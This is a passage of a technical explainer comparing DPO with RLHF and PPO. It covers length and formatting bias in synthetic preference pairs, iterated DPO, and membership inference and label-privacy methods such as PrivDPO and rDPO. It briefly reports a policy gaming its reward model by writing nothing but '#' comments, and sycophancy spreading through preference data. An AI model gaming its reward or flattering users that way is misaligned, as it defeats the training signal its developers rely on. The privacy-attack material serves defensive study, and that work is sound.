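In the second stage of RLHF, the policy occasionally writes a padded summary, the reward model gives it the highest score, and PPO makes such summaries more likely. Suppose the reference policy writes y₃ once in 100 samples and splits the rest equally between the other two summaries. Under the judge's weights, the ideal policy writes y₃ 4% of the time when β is 0.5, 12% when β is 0.25 and 75% when β is 0.1. Under people's weights, it would almost never write y₃.

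DPO never trains on the padded summary itself, so the effect depends on how the network generalises from the shorter pairs. Training on fixed pairs can push a stylistic feature far beyond its range in the data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The average number of these headings per response rose from 5.9 to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average from 5.9 to 1.1.

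RLHF gives developers an extra opportunity to correct a bias towards long answers, because they can check how the reward model's scores vary with length and subtract a length penalty before PPO begins. With DPO, they have to change the pairs or the loss. Curci and colleagues use a common variant of the loss that divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens. The ordinary log ratio is a sum over tokens, so raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01 adds 1 to the ratio of a 100-token response and 4 to that of a 400-token response. Dividing by length removes this advantage, but the labels still favour long answers if the judge does.

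### Responses from another model

The origin of the responses matters even when every label is correct. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

DPO's implicit reward for a response is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of how often it is chosen to how often it is rejected. A reward model minimises the same loss on the same pairs and, if it is flexible enough, learns the same log ratio. The formula alone therefore doesn't establish Pan and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and RLHF may reach very different policies when people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The methods differ in which responses they then use to train the policy.

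DPO trains on the responses in the dataset. If another model wrote them, many training steps adjust the probability of text that the policy rarely produces. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO does not directly adjust the probability of a good response missing from the data, although in a real network, training on other texts can still change it.

In RLHF, responses from another model affect only the reward model, which may then have to score text unlike its training data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a Llama 3 8B policy trained with PPO and a 70B reward model averaged 65.8 on the paper's benchmarks when the prompts came from UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train the reward model. With a mixture containing more maths and coding prompts, the average fell to 58.9 and the reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The same change lowered the average of a policy based on Llama 2 13B by only 0.4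 points, so this risk varies greatly between policies.

A further problem arises when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. Anything that distinguishes the two models then looks like a preference. Curci and colleagues measure this with a classifier that sees only one feature of each response and has to guess which response is the chosen one. Its accuracy is

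1/2 + 1/2 × | p_c − p_r |

where p_c and p_r are the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have the feature. If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, a classifier that looks only for bullet points is right 75% of the time. More pairs from the same two models leave that figure unchanged. If the models differ in no other way, Pan and colleagues' formula with β at 0.5 multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer by 87. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn to reward bullet points just as strongly.

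With a larger pool of models and a judge that ignores formatting, the model that uses the most bullet points writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so bullet points largely stop predicting the label. Features that correlate with quality across the whole pool still predict it, as length does if stronger models generally write longer answers.

### Good answers or clear contrasts

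Researchers disagree about what makes a synthetic pair useful for DPO. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, on UltraFeedback prompts. Each prompt had five responses, ranked by a reward model. They evaluated the results mainly with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with a reference model's and corrects for length.

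When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, replacing a low-quality chosen response with the best one raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, replacing a high-quality rejected response with the worst one raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%. In another test, improving the chosen responses while keeping a similar quality gap between chosen and rejected responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with the same chosen responses added 0.8 to 1.4.

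Machines both ranked the responses and did the main evaluation, so part of this "quality" may be a style that machine evaluators score highly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best ones added only 1.1 points.

Geng and colleagues got good results from much weaker responses. Under their delta learning hypothesis, a difference in quality between two responses can improve a model even if neither is better than what the model already writes. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For the original Tülu 3 preference data, strong models wrote responses to 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored them. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge. Training on these pairs raised the model's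 average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, averages 57.5.

The contrast between chosen and rejected responses is essential, because imitating weak text makes the model worse. In a smaller test, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chosen responses from weaker models lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, paired with even weaker ones, raised it to 64.5.

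Pan and colleagues' formula allows a policy to be much better than its chosen responses, although they think it unreasonable to expect this. Suppose the reference policy writes good and bad answers equally often, the rejected responses are also half good and half bad, and 60% of the chosen responses are good. With β at 1, DPO produces good answers 60% of the time, a good-to-bad ratio of 1.5. With β at 0.1, a common setting, it raises that ratio to the tenth power, and 98% of answers are good. A small but consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses can therefore take the policy well past the chosen responses, which is welcome if the difference is in accuracy but harmful if it is in length.

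The two studies' findings conflict less than their headline claims. Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always treating the larger model's response as the better one. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were roughly as good as those of the model being trained. Widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses helped up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Training on responses from the 72B model paired with those from the 32B or 14B model made the model worse. The probability of both responses fell during this training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this does particular harm when both are much better than the model's own answers.

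When GPT-4o relabelled the 3B and 1.5B pairs, it disagreed with the ranking by model size on 19.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels nevertheless gave an average of 62.9, close to the 63.4 from ranking by size. Label noise that changes about a fifth of the labels evidently matters little when the rest provide a useful training signal.

Curci and colleagues dispute that two models are enough in general. They took the judged preference data for OLMo 2 1B, another open model, and replaced all the responses with ones from a larger and a smaller model of the same family. The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the two-model datasets lowered it by an average of 0.14 points.

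Length was an obvious cue to the chosen response in several of these datasets. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo 2 pairs also gave poor results, even though the chosen response was longer in less than half of them, so Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on only the formatting features of answers to maths problems. For two of the model pairs, it ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% and 100% of the time. Policies trained on two-model data also learned to rank their training pairs far more accurately, but without a matching improvement on the benchmarks.

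To test this explanation, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models in three tiers of ability, still without a judge. The benchmark gain rose from the two-model average of 0.55 points to 1.45 for Qwen2-1.5B, and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B. It rose slightly for Qwen1.5-4B and not at all for Mistral-7B, and the judged data still produced much larger gains. The cause is still uncertain because the new datasets may also have had larger quality gaps, and Curci and colleagues didn't remove the formatting cues directly. Generator cues also don't explain why pairs from two Qwen models matched the judged data for OLMo 2 7B in tests by Geng and colleagues.

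*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later family of open models trained with both approaches. The reasoning models used 200,000 pairs contrasting answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B, partly because there were too few open reasoning models to form a diverse pool. Further fine-tuning on the larger model's answers alone had made the model worse. The chat models also used pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and the paper reports that the two kinds of pair complemented each other. An earlier update to the judged data, which replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and used newer models to write the responses, had brought no gains and some losses. The developers also adjusted the pairs to counter a bias towards long answers.

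Some unwanted traits may be harder to find in preference data than length. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) is about how a tendency to agree with users spreads through preference pairs with neutral content. Its experiments include training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on Olmo 3's preference data. If a trait can spread through neutral pairs, filtering the data by topic won't remove it.

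### Pairs that the policy writes itself

To build on-policy pairs, a developer samples several responses from the policy, scores them with a reward model or an LLM judge, and pairs a good one with a bad one. DPO then trains on text the policy produces, including its own mistakes, which avoids the mismatch with other models' responses. Because the same model writes both responses, the pairs contain no cues from using different models, and a feature such as bullet points can predict the label only if it affects quality or the scorer is biased towards it.

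Pan and colleagues mixed rejected responses from the policy into the UltraFeedback pairs. A 10% share of on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. A 20% share was no better in either case. *Tulu 3* (2024) likewise combined responses from its own models with responses from other models.

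Many developers sample five responses per prompt and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tried this with up to 200 samples per prompt on four models based on Llama 3 and Mistral. More samples did not lastingly improve the policy and in some cases made it worse. They then chose responses by their position in each prompt's distribution of scores and tested all 21 pairs of seven positions.

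Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% when trained on pairs whose chosen response scored two standard deviations above the mean reward and whose rejected response scored two below. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave a rate about 3 points lower. The rate was only 34.6% when the rejected response scored one standard deviation above the mean. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the pairs with the most extreme scores gave the lowest training loss but not the best policies. Choosing the highest-scoring of 200 samples may add to the problem, because the reward model often overrates that response.

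None of their 84 policies did worse than the model it started from. By contrast, pairs from the largest Qwen models made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse, although the two studies used different benchmarks. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies a similar recipe to AI agents that do research tasks, as a cheaper alternative to online reinforcement learning. For each task, it pairs the agent's two best-scoring attempts with the two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs.

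One round of on-policy pairs becomes outdated as the policy changes, so iterated DPO collects new pairs as training proceeds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the version closest to RLHF, usually called online DPO:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.
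4. Update the policy with the DPO loss on these pairs, then start again.

Like RLHF, this procedure needs a reward model, but it doesn't need PPO's critic. A wrong label in the original data now affects the policy only through the reward model's scores, as in RLHF. But DPO keeps only the order of the two responses, so a score gap of 0.1 produces the same label as a gap of 3, while the size of the score directly affects PPO's updates.

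Iteration can also magnify a scorer's bias. Suppose each round uses the latest policy as its new reference policy, and DPO fits the scorer's reward r exactly. After k rounds, the policy is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp( k × r(x, y) / β )

When each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, k rounds with the same scorer produce the same policy as a single round with β divided by k. If the scorer adds 0.35 to the reward of long answers and β is 0.5, the odds of a long answer double in each round. A policy that starts with 50% long answers writes them 67% of the time after one round, 80% after two and 97% after five. Keeping the original reference policy throughout, as RLHF normally does, prevents this compounding.

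*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that repeated training on one AI annotator's judgments can lead to overfitting or degeneracy. An evaluation by the same annotator could miss the problem, since the policy would score higher for learning the annotator's biases. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of pair selection for online DPO, uses one LLM to label the training pairs and another to evaluate the policy. Using a separate evaluator helps only with biases that the two LLMs don't share.

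### When the data matters more than the algorithm

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* offers the clearest comparison, because it trained models with both methods on the same five datasets. PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO. Each dataset had 60,908 pairs, except Chatbot Arena, which had 20,465. The starting model, Tülu 2 13B, averaged 56.8 across the paper's benchmark categories.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | DPO | PPO |
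|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | human annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | machine | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | machine | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Changing the dataset shifted the average by up to 6.3 points under either method, while changing the method shifted it by at most 1.2 points, and by 0.7 on average. These models are now old, but few later studies repeat the comparison on machine-labelled pairs.

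Whether people or machines made the labels matters less. Across a wider set of datasets, DPO models averaged between 51.5 and 58.1 with human labels and between 56.9 and 61.0 with synthetic data. AlpacaFarm, which exists in both forms, gave 56.2 with human labels and 56.9 with GPT-4 labels, though the GPT-4 version had twice as many pairs. How a judge scores responses also matters. For UltraFeedback, averaging separate scores for aspects such as helpfulness gave 61.0, and a single overall score gave 60.3.

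Human preferences can be systematically biased too. The researchers infer from their results that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. Training on these preferences lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO, but only to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by less than a point. This suggests that a separate reward model can reduce the effect of a systematic bias, but the evidence comes from a single dataset. PPO's advantage in coding was more consistent, ranging from 0.5 to 6.6 points, but its truthfulness scores were on average 2.5 points lower than DPO's.

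The choice of algorithm can matter more when it gives the policy better feedback than the preference pairs contain. After DPO, the Olmo 3 developers trained their reasoning models with a variant of GRPO. Programs checked the answers where possible, and an LLM judge scored the rest. The table shows results for the 7B reasoning model on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judges their general quality.

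| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The synthetic pairs produced most of the improvement in judged quality but slightly weakened instruction following, which reinforcement learning then improved by more than 12 points. The two stages ran in sequence on different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison of algorithms. Iterated DPO could also use a program to label fresh responses and might have achieved some of the same gain.

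If the pairs are fixed and an LLM judge is the only source of feedback, developers will probably gain more from better pairs than from switching between DPO and PPO. If they can get accurate feedback on new responses, a method that uses it is likely to help more than further improving the old pairs.

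## Which method reveals more of its preference data

A model that memorises its training pairs may also reveal which pairs it was trained on. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that prompts in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data can resemble real questions about health, law or money. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record, such as a prompt with two responses, tries to work out whether a model was trained on it. If a clinic trained the model on its patients' conversations, an attacker who correctly identifies a conversation as training data learns that it came from one of the clinic's patients.

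DPO seems more exposed to such attacks because it trains directly on the stored responses, which influence a PPO policy only through the reward model's scores. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exposing Privacy Gaps* that DPO therefore overfits its preference data more than PPO does, which makes the data easier to recognise.

Their theoretical argument compares upper bounds on each policy's shortfall. DPO's bound is tighter on the preference data and looser on new data, which they interpret as overfitting. But the actual shortfalls may not follow the same order as the bounds, and the analysis omits the KL penalty by setting β to zero.

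### How the attack scores a pair

For a single response, the attack compares its probability under the trained policy with its probability under the reference policy. This is the same ratio whose logarithm gives DPO's implicit reward. A preferred response with an unusually high ratio, or a rejected one with an unusually low ratio, probably came from the training data. For a whole pair, the score is

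π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) − π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)

In the earlier DPO example, training made y₁ about 148 times as likely and y₂ about 1/148 as likely, so the pair scores about 148. Training also affects similar pairs outside the training data, but usually less. If it made the preferred response in one of those pairs 20 times as likely, that pair would score about 20.

Feng and colleagues measure an attack's success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random training pair scores higher than a random unseen pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. They used pairs of Stack Exchange answers, ranked by votes, and pairs of IMDB film reviews, ranked by how positive they are. The table shows the AUC for whole pairs.

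| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.910 | 0.536 | 0.762 | 0.528 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.916 | 0.517 | 0.704 | 0.520 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| OpenLlama 3B | 0.934 | 0.516 | 0.509 | 0.517 |
| OpenLlama 7B | 0.907 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

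On Stack Exchange, the attack works very well against DPO and hardly at all against PPO. PPO protected privacy better without learning less, at least as judged by the reward model. With Mistral 7B, the average reward rose from −1.95 before preference training to −0.77 with PPO and −1.04 with DPO.

On IMDB, the gap almost disappears for the three largest models. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the easier task, since Mistral 7B could tell preferred reviews from rejected ones with over 90% accuracy after training on a fifth of the data. This fits DPO's weighting, under which pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled change it little. Pairs with wrong labels or unusual but sincere preferences change it much more, so they may be the easiest to detect as training data, although the experiment didn't test this.

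The attack didn't always perform close to chance on models trained with PPO. When it scored only the preferred IMDB review, its AUC for GPT-2 large was 0.611 with PPO and 0.615 with DPO.

The attacker needs the trained model's probabilities and, ideally, the model it started from. Both are often available when a developer fine-tunes an open model. An approximate reference model also works, though less well. When Feng and colleagues swapped the reference models of the two OpenLlama sizes, the attack's AUC on Stack Exchange fell from 0.934 to 0.863 for the 3B model and from 0.907 to 0.882 for the 7B model. Older attacks that look only at individual responses did much worse, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.64 against DPO on this dataset.

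Even with a high AUC, an attacker may be unsure whether a particular pair was in the training data. Suppose the scores of training pairs and unseen pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. At an AUC of 0.93, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of unseen pairs would catch about 41% of the training pairs. If half of all candidate pairs come from the training data, about 98% of the flagged pairs are training pairs. If only one candidate in a thousand does, the share falls to 4%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the precision of LiRA, a leading attack, fell substantially under realistic conditions when models generalised well.

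The attack also measures only part of the privacy risk. With data like TL;DR, an attacker would want to know which summary the annotator preferred. Feng and colleagues didn't measure how often an attacker could recover that choice.

### How often a model copies its preference data

A model can also leak data by reproducing it. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested this with 6,554 Python programs that Gemini Ultra had written for a fictitious cryptography library. They removed a piece of code from each program and asked the trained model to fill the gap. They counted an answer as memorised if it nearly matched the original code and was not produced by a control model that hadn't seen the programs.

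The missing piece was an invented file path containing personal details, such as a name, in some programs and a randomly chosen line in the others. For direct preference training, Pappu and colleagues used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that also trains on the stored responses. The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing piece.

| Training method | Random lines | File paths |
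|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the programs | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward models had clearly learned the data, since they gave high scores to the preferred file paths and low scores to the others, but very little of it reached the policy. Pappu and colleagues weakened the KL penalty to see whether more would get through. The policy then over-optimised the reward by writing nothing but "#", the symbol that begins a Python comment, without revealing the programs. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines in these programs, so the reward model had probably learned to give them high scores.

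The comparison between IPO and RLHF is less controlled than it appears in the table. The RLHF policy was a version of Gemini Nano-1 with extra training on code, optimised with a variant of REINFORCE rather than PPO. The IPO models were Gemma models, and the control was the original pretrained Gemma. The control may have failed to complete lines that any model trained in code completion could guess, which would inflate IPO's rate. On file paths, the data closest to personal information, the two methods differed by less than a percentage point.

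RLHF also doesn't fully erase what a model memorised earlier. Pappu and colleagues started one policy from a model that had memorised 319 of the random lines during fine-tuning, and 43–47% of these were still memorised after reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred responses when another model wrote the responses in a public dataset. If developers do this and then train with PPO, the policy could reveal those responses even though PPO itself never uses them.

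### What reinforcement learning does reveal

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) show in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that models can also reproduce data from reinforcement learning. They had open-weight models generate text without a question, then searched the published training data for the example closest in meaning to each output.

Barbero and colleagues recovered supervised fine-tuning examples from OLMo 2, many of them with small changes such as different numbers in a multiple-choice question. Ordinary string matching would have missed most of these and undercounted the recovered data by at least a factor of ten. Pappu and colleagues' low figures for RLHF may also be undercounts, because they included only near-exact copies. Barbero and colleagues didn't study the 378,000 preference pairs from OLMo 2's DPO stage, so their results don't show whether DPO or RLHF leaks more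 preference data.

For reinforcement learning, Barbero and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a version of Qwen 2.5 trained with PPO on maths questions with known answers. The model reproduced some training questions word for word, followed by its reasoning and the correct answer. Training also made the model more likely to generate many of the questions, raising the probability of some from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The researchers find this surprising because PPO doesn't directly train the policy to write its prompts, and they don't settle on a cause.

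A probability of 10⁻¹¹ is already high for a whole question, so Qwen may have seen similar questions in pretraining. The measurement covers only questions from the training set, and some of the increase may reflect a greater tendency to write maths questions. The correct answers are weak evidence of leakage, because a model can solve a question without having memorised it.

These findings are compatible with the low AUCs for PPO. Feng and colleagues looked for traces of stored responses, which the PPO policy never trains on, while Barbero and colleagues recovered questions given to the policy as prompts. Open-Reasoner-Zero also had no human preference data to reveal. However, the extraction results do show that reinforcement learning can leave a recognisable trace of its data.

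Pappu and colleagues found much less copying of prompts. Even with a weak KL penalty and about 70 passes through the data, their policy memorised fewer than 0.5% of its reinforcement learning prompts. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a prompt and checked whether its continuation was nearly identical to the rest of the prompt, a stricter test than checking for similar meaning.

An attacker may be able to identify training prompts even if the model copies nothing. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more often a model solves a prompt's task after reinforcement learning than before, and how far its responses have shifted. On maths questions, this method identified training prompts with an AUC of about 0.8, clearly better than attacks that score a fixed text. The signal was weaker for questions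 that the model could already solve, much as DPO's easy IMDB pairs left little trace.

The method needs a way to check answers, so it doesn't directly extend to subjective preferences. But PPO training on human preferences also changes how a policy responds to its training prompts, and Feng and colleagues' attack isn't designed to detect that change. *Leaky Students* (2026) found a similar gap in a form of distillation where a student model learns from its own outputs and never receives the reference answers as training input. The student's new outputs still revealed training-set membership that a test based on the probability of the reference answers could miss.

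These results suggest that PPO may reveal its prompts even when it does not reveal the stored responses. Developers can reduce that risk by using different prompts to train the reward model and the policy. In one test, Pappu and colleagues trained the reward model on Anthropic's data and the policy on prompts from another dataset, LIMA. They found very little memorisation of the reward model's data. DPO has no equivalent option when the private pairs are its training set.

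### The reward model as a source of leakage

PPO's apparent advantage applies only to the policy. The reward model trains on the stored responses with the same kind of loss as DPO, so anyone who can obtain its scores can look for unusually large margins. In Pappu and colleagues' tests, reward models trained on the file paths gave preferred and rejected examples clearly different scores, while one that hadn't trained on them gave both similar scores. An organisation that publishes its reward model along with the policy may therefore lose much of the protection the second stage provides.

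A reward model kept on a private server can still leak its preference data if the organisation uses it to choose answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and the service returns the one that the reward model scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) warns that each selection leaks a little information about the reward model's training data and that the leakage accumulates over many queries. Suppose two responses have almost equal scores, and one preference pair in the training data raises the first response's score just above the second's. The service will then choose the first over the second whenever both are sampled, so a small change in the scores can become visible in its output.

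### Stronger attacks and untested cases

Feng and colleagues compared models with up to 7 billion parameters, all trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. They expected LoRA to keep the policy close to the reference policy. Full training could leave clearer traces of the preference data under either method. Pappu and colleagues tested RLHF on the larger Gemini Pro and again found little copying, but their largest IPO models had 7 billion parameters.

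PPO's near-chance scores could also be due to a weak attack. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that strong attacks can succeed on pretrained language models, where simpler ones often do little better than guessing. But the strong attacks reached an AUC of 0.7 only when training differed from normal practice.

*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) applies this approach with LiRA-J, a version of LiRA designed for preference records. It compares the most common post-training methods and examines how regularisation affects the risk, which makes it a more demanding test than the probability ratios Feng and colleagues used. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) instead keeps the DPO loss and adds preference pairs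 that favour privacy.

Neither Feng and colleagues nor Pappu and colleagues tested online DPO. If human annotators' pairs train only its reward model, they affect the policy only indirectly, as in RLHF, so online DPO might protect them about as well as PPO does. If an attack on online DPO scored low, that would show only that this attack had failed, whereas differential privacy limits how much any attack can reveal.

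## Privacy for the preference label alone

An attacker who knows a prompt and its two responses may still want to learn which response the annotator chose. Jiang and colleagues measured this risk by guessing that the annotator preferred the response whose probability had risen more since pretraining. Some of these guesses are right because the policy has learned what people generally like, so the researchers counted only how much more the guesses improved on training pairs than on unseen ones. After ordinary DPO, this advantage was 7.4 to 9.8 percentage points on three datasets. With their own method, PrivDPO, it stayed below 1 point at ε = 0.5.

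The attack is simple. Label privacy at ε = 0.5 still allows an attacker who starts with no idea which response won to raise their accuracy from 50% to 62%. This attack gained less than that even against DPO with no protection, so the low figure for PrivDPO is little evidence of how it would fare against stronger attacks.

### When protecting the label is enough

Label privacy is enough if publishing every prompt and response would harm nobody. The guarantee compares two datasets that contain the same texts and differ in one label, so it doesn't hide whether a text was in the data.

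The guarantee also does not hide what an attacker can work out from other sources. If an attacker is already 90% sure how an annotator voted, then at ε = 1, seeing the trained model and all its saved checkpoints can move that confidence only to between 77% and 96%.

Fine-tuning before preference training can break the privacy guarantee. Fine-tuning on only the preferred responses, as Rafailov and colleagues suggest for data from another model, reveals the labels because it makes only those responses more likely. Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tune equally on both responses in each pair. Swapping the label then leaves the loss unchanged, so this stage reveals nothing about the labels. RLHF needs the same precaution if its policy starts from a model fine-tuned on the preference data.

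### Randomise first, then correct the loss

The general method is to flip some of the labels using randomised response, then train with a loss that cancels the effect of the flips on average. Training uses only the randomised labels and public texts, so by the post-processing rule it causes no further privacy loss. This holds for both DPO policies and reward models, and for any number of passes through the data.

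Robust DPO (rDPO), the unbiased loss that Chowdhury and colleagues designed for accidental errors, fits this recipe because the trainer knows the flip rate.

### How PrivDPO randomises the update

PrivDPO adds its randomness during training instead of flipping labels beforehand. If the annotator preferred y₁, the DPO gradient for the pair is

−β ψ v, where v = ∇ log π(y₁|x) − ∇ log π(y₂|x)

The vector v is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y₁ more likely and y₂ less likely. The scalar ψ is the familiar DPO weight, the probability that the policy assigns to the ordering that contradicts the label. Reversing the label turns v into −v and ψ into 1 − ψ, so the gradient becomes

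−β (ψ − 1) v

Both gradients lie on the same line, and the public texts and the current policy determine that line. A model may have billions of parameters, but the private label affects only whether the number in front of v is ψ or ψ − 1. PrivDPO replaces this number with a random one:

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1, the added term 1/(e^ε − 1) is about 0.58. If the policy is undecided about a pair, ψ is 0.5, so PrivDPO uses 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%. The average is 0.73 × 1.08 − 0.27 × 1.08 ≈ 0.5, the value ordinary DPO would use.

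If the annotator had preferred y₂, the same two numbers would appear in front of v with their probabilities swapped. Someone who sees 1.08 can conclude only that a preference for y₁ was e times as likely to produce it as a preference for y₂, which is the ratio that ε = 1 allows. The same holds at any value of ψ. If the policy already favours y₁ and ψ is 0.05, the possible values are 0.63 and −1.53, and their probability-weighted average is still ψ.

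The drawback is higher variance. The table shows the two values for an undecided pair, their standard deviation, and the standard deviation of the mean over a batch of 64 such pairs.

| ε | Possible values | Standard deviation | After averaging 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±10.0 | 10.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | ±2.04 | 1.98 | 0.25 |
| 1 | ±1.08 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| 2 | ±0.66 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

At ε = 1, the remaining noise is about a quarter of the true value of 0.5. At ε = 0.1, it is two and a half times that value, so a single batch gives very little information about the right direction.

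PrivDPO does not need to handle each pair's gradient separately. Multiplying a pair's loss by a constant multiplies its gradient by the same constant, so the trainer computes ψ, draws the random value, and multiplies the loss by the ratio of the two. For the undecided pair at ε = 1, the multiplier is 2.16 or −2.16. Training frameworks that split a large model across many processors can do this without modification.

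DP-SGD, by contrast, adds noise to every parameter. Jiang and colleagues argue that PrivDPO has much less total error if the vectors v for different pairs mostly lie in a few shared directions. To check this, they took 32 gradient samples from a 3-billion-parameter model and found that the 20 largest components explained 89% of the variation. This is weak support, because 32 samples can have at most 32 components, and 20 of them would explain about 63% even if all 32 were equally important.

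### The same update as rDPO

Jiang and colleagues neither cite rDPO nor compare PrivDPO with it, but the two methods' formulas imply that they make the same update. Neither paper states this result, so it is derived below from those formulas.

The rDPO loss gives a recorded label the weight ψ + p/(1 − 2p). With the flip rate of randomised response, p = 1/(1 + e^ε), the added term is

p / (1 − 2p) = [ 1/(e^ε + 1) ] / [ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) ] = 1/(e^ε − 1)

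Suppose again that the annotator preferred y₁. Randomised response keeps the label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and rDPO then multiplies v by ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1). Otherwise the recorded label favours y₂. The ordinary weight for that label is 1 − ψ, and the push goes in the direction −v, so rDPO multiplies v by

−[ (1 − ψ) + 1/(e^ε − 1) ] = ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1)

PrivDPO's two values and their probabilities are the same, so for any pair and any state of the policy, its random gradient has exactly the same distribution as rDPO's gradient on a label from randomised response. If both methods pass through the data once, the whole training run has the same distribution too.

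Jiang and colleagues write in the PrivDPO paper that removing the bias of flipped labels requires the particular structure of DPO and that simple post-processing of the labels is not enough. But rDPO removes the bias by such post-processing, which contradicts their claim.

Randomised response can run on the annotator's device, so the organisation doesn't have to see the true labels. PrivDPO requires annotators to trust the organisation with their true labels, because it uses them to compute ψ during training.

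The two methods also differ when training makes several passes over the data. PrivDPO draws new noise each time it uses a pair, so the privacy losses add up. To keep the total at ε = 1 over three passes, each pass would have to run at ε = 1/3. Even averaged over the three passes, the random scalar for a pair would have a standard deviation of about 1.7, compared with 0.96 for a single draw at ε = 1. A trainer who applies random flipping to each label once can reuse the resulting labels with no further privacy loss, although a large network may memorise flips that stay fixed.

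The same algebra covers reward models. The gradient of the reward model's loss on the pair is

−σ(−m) × [ ∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂) ]

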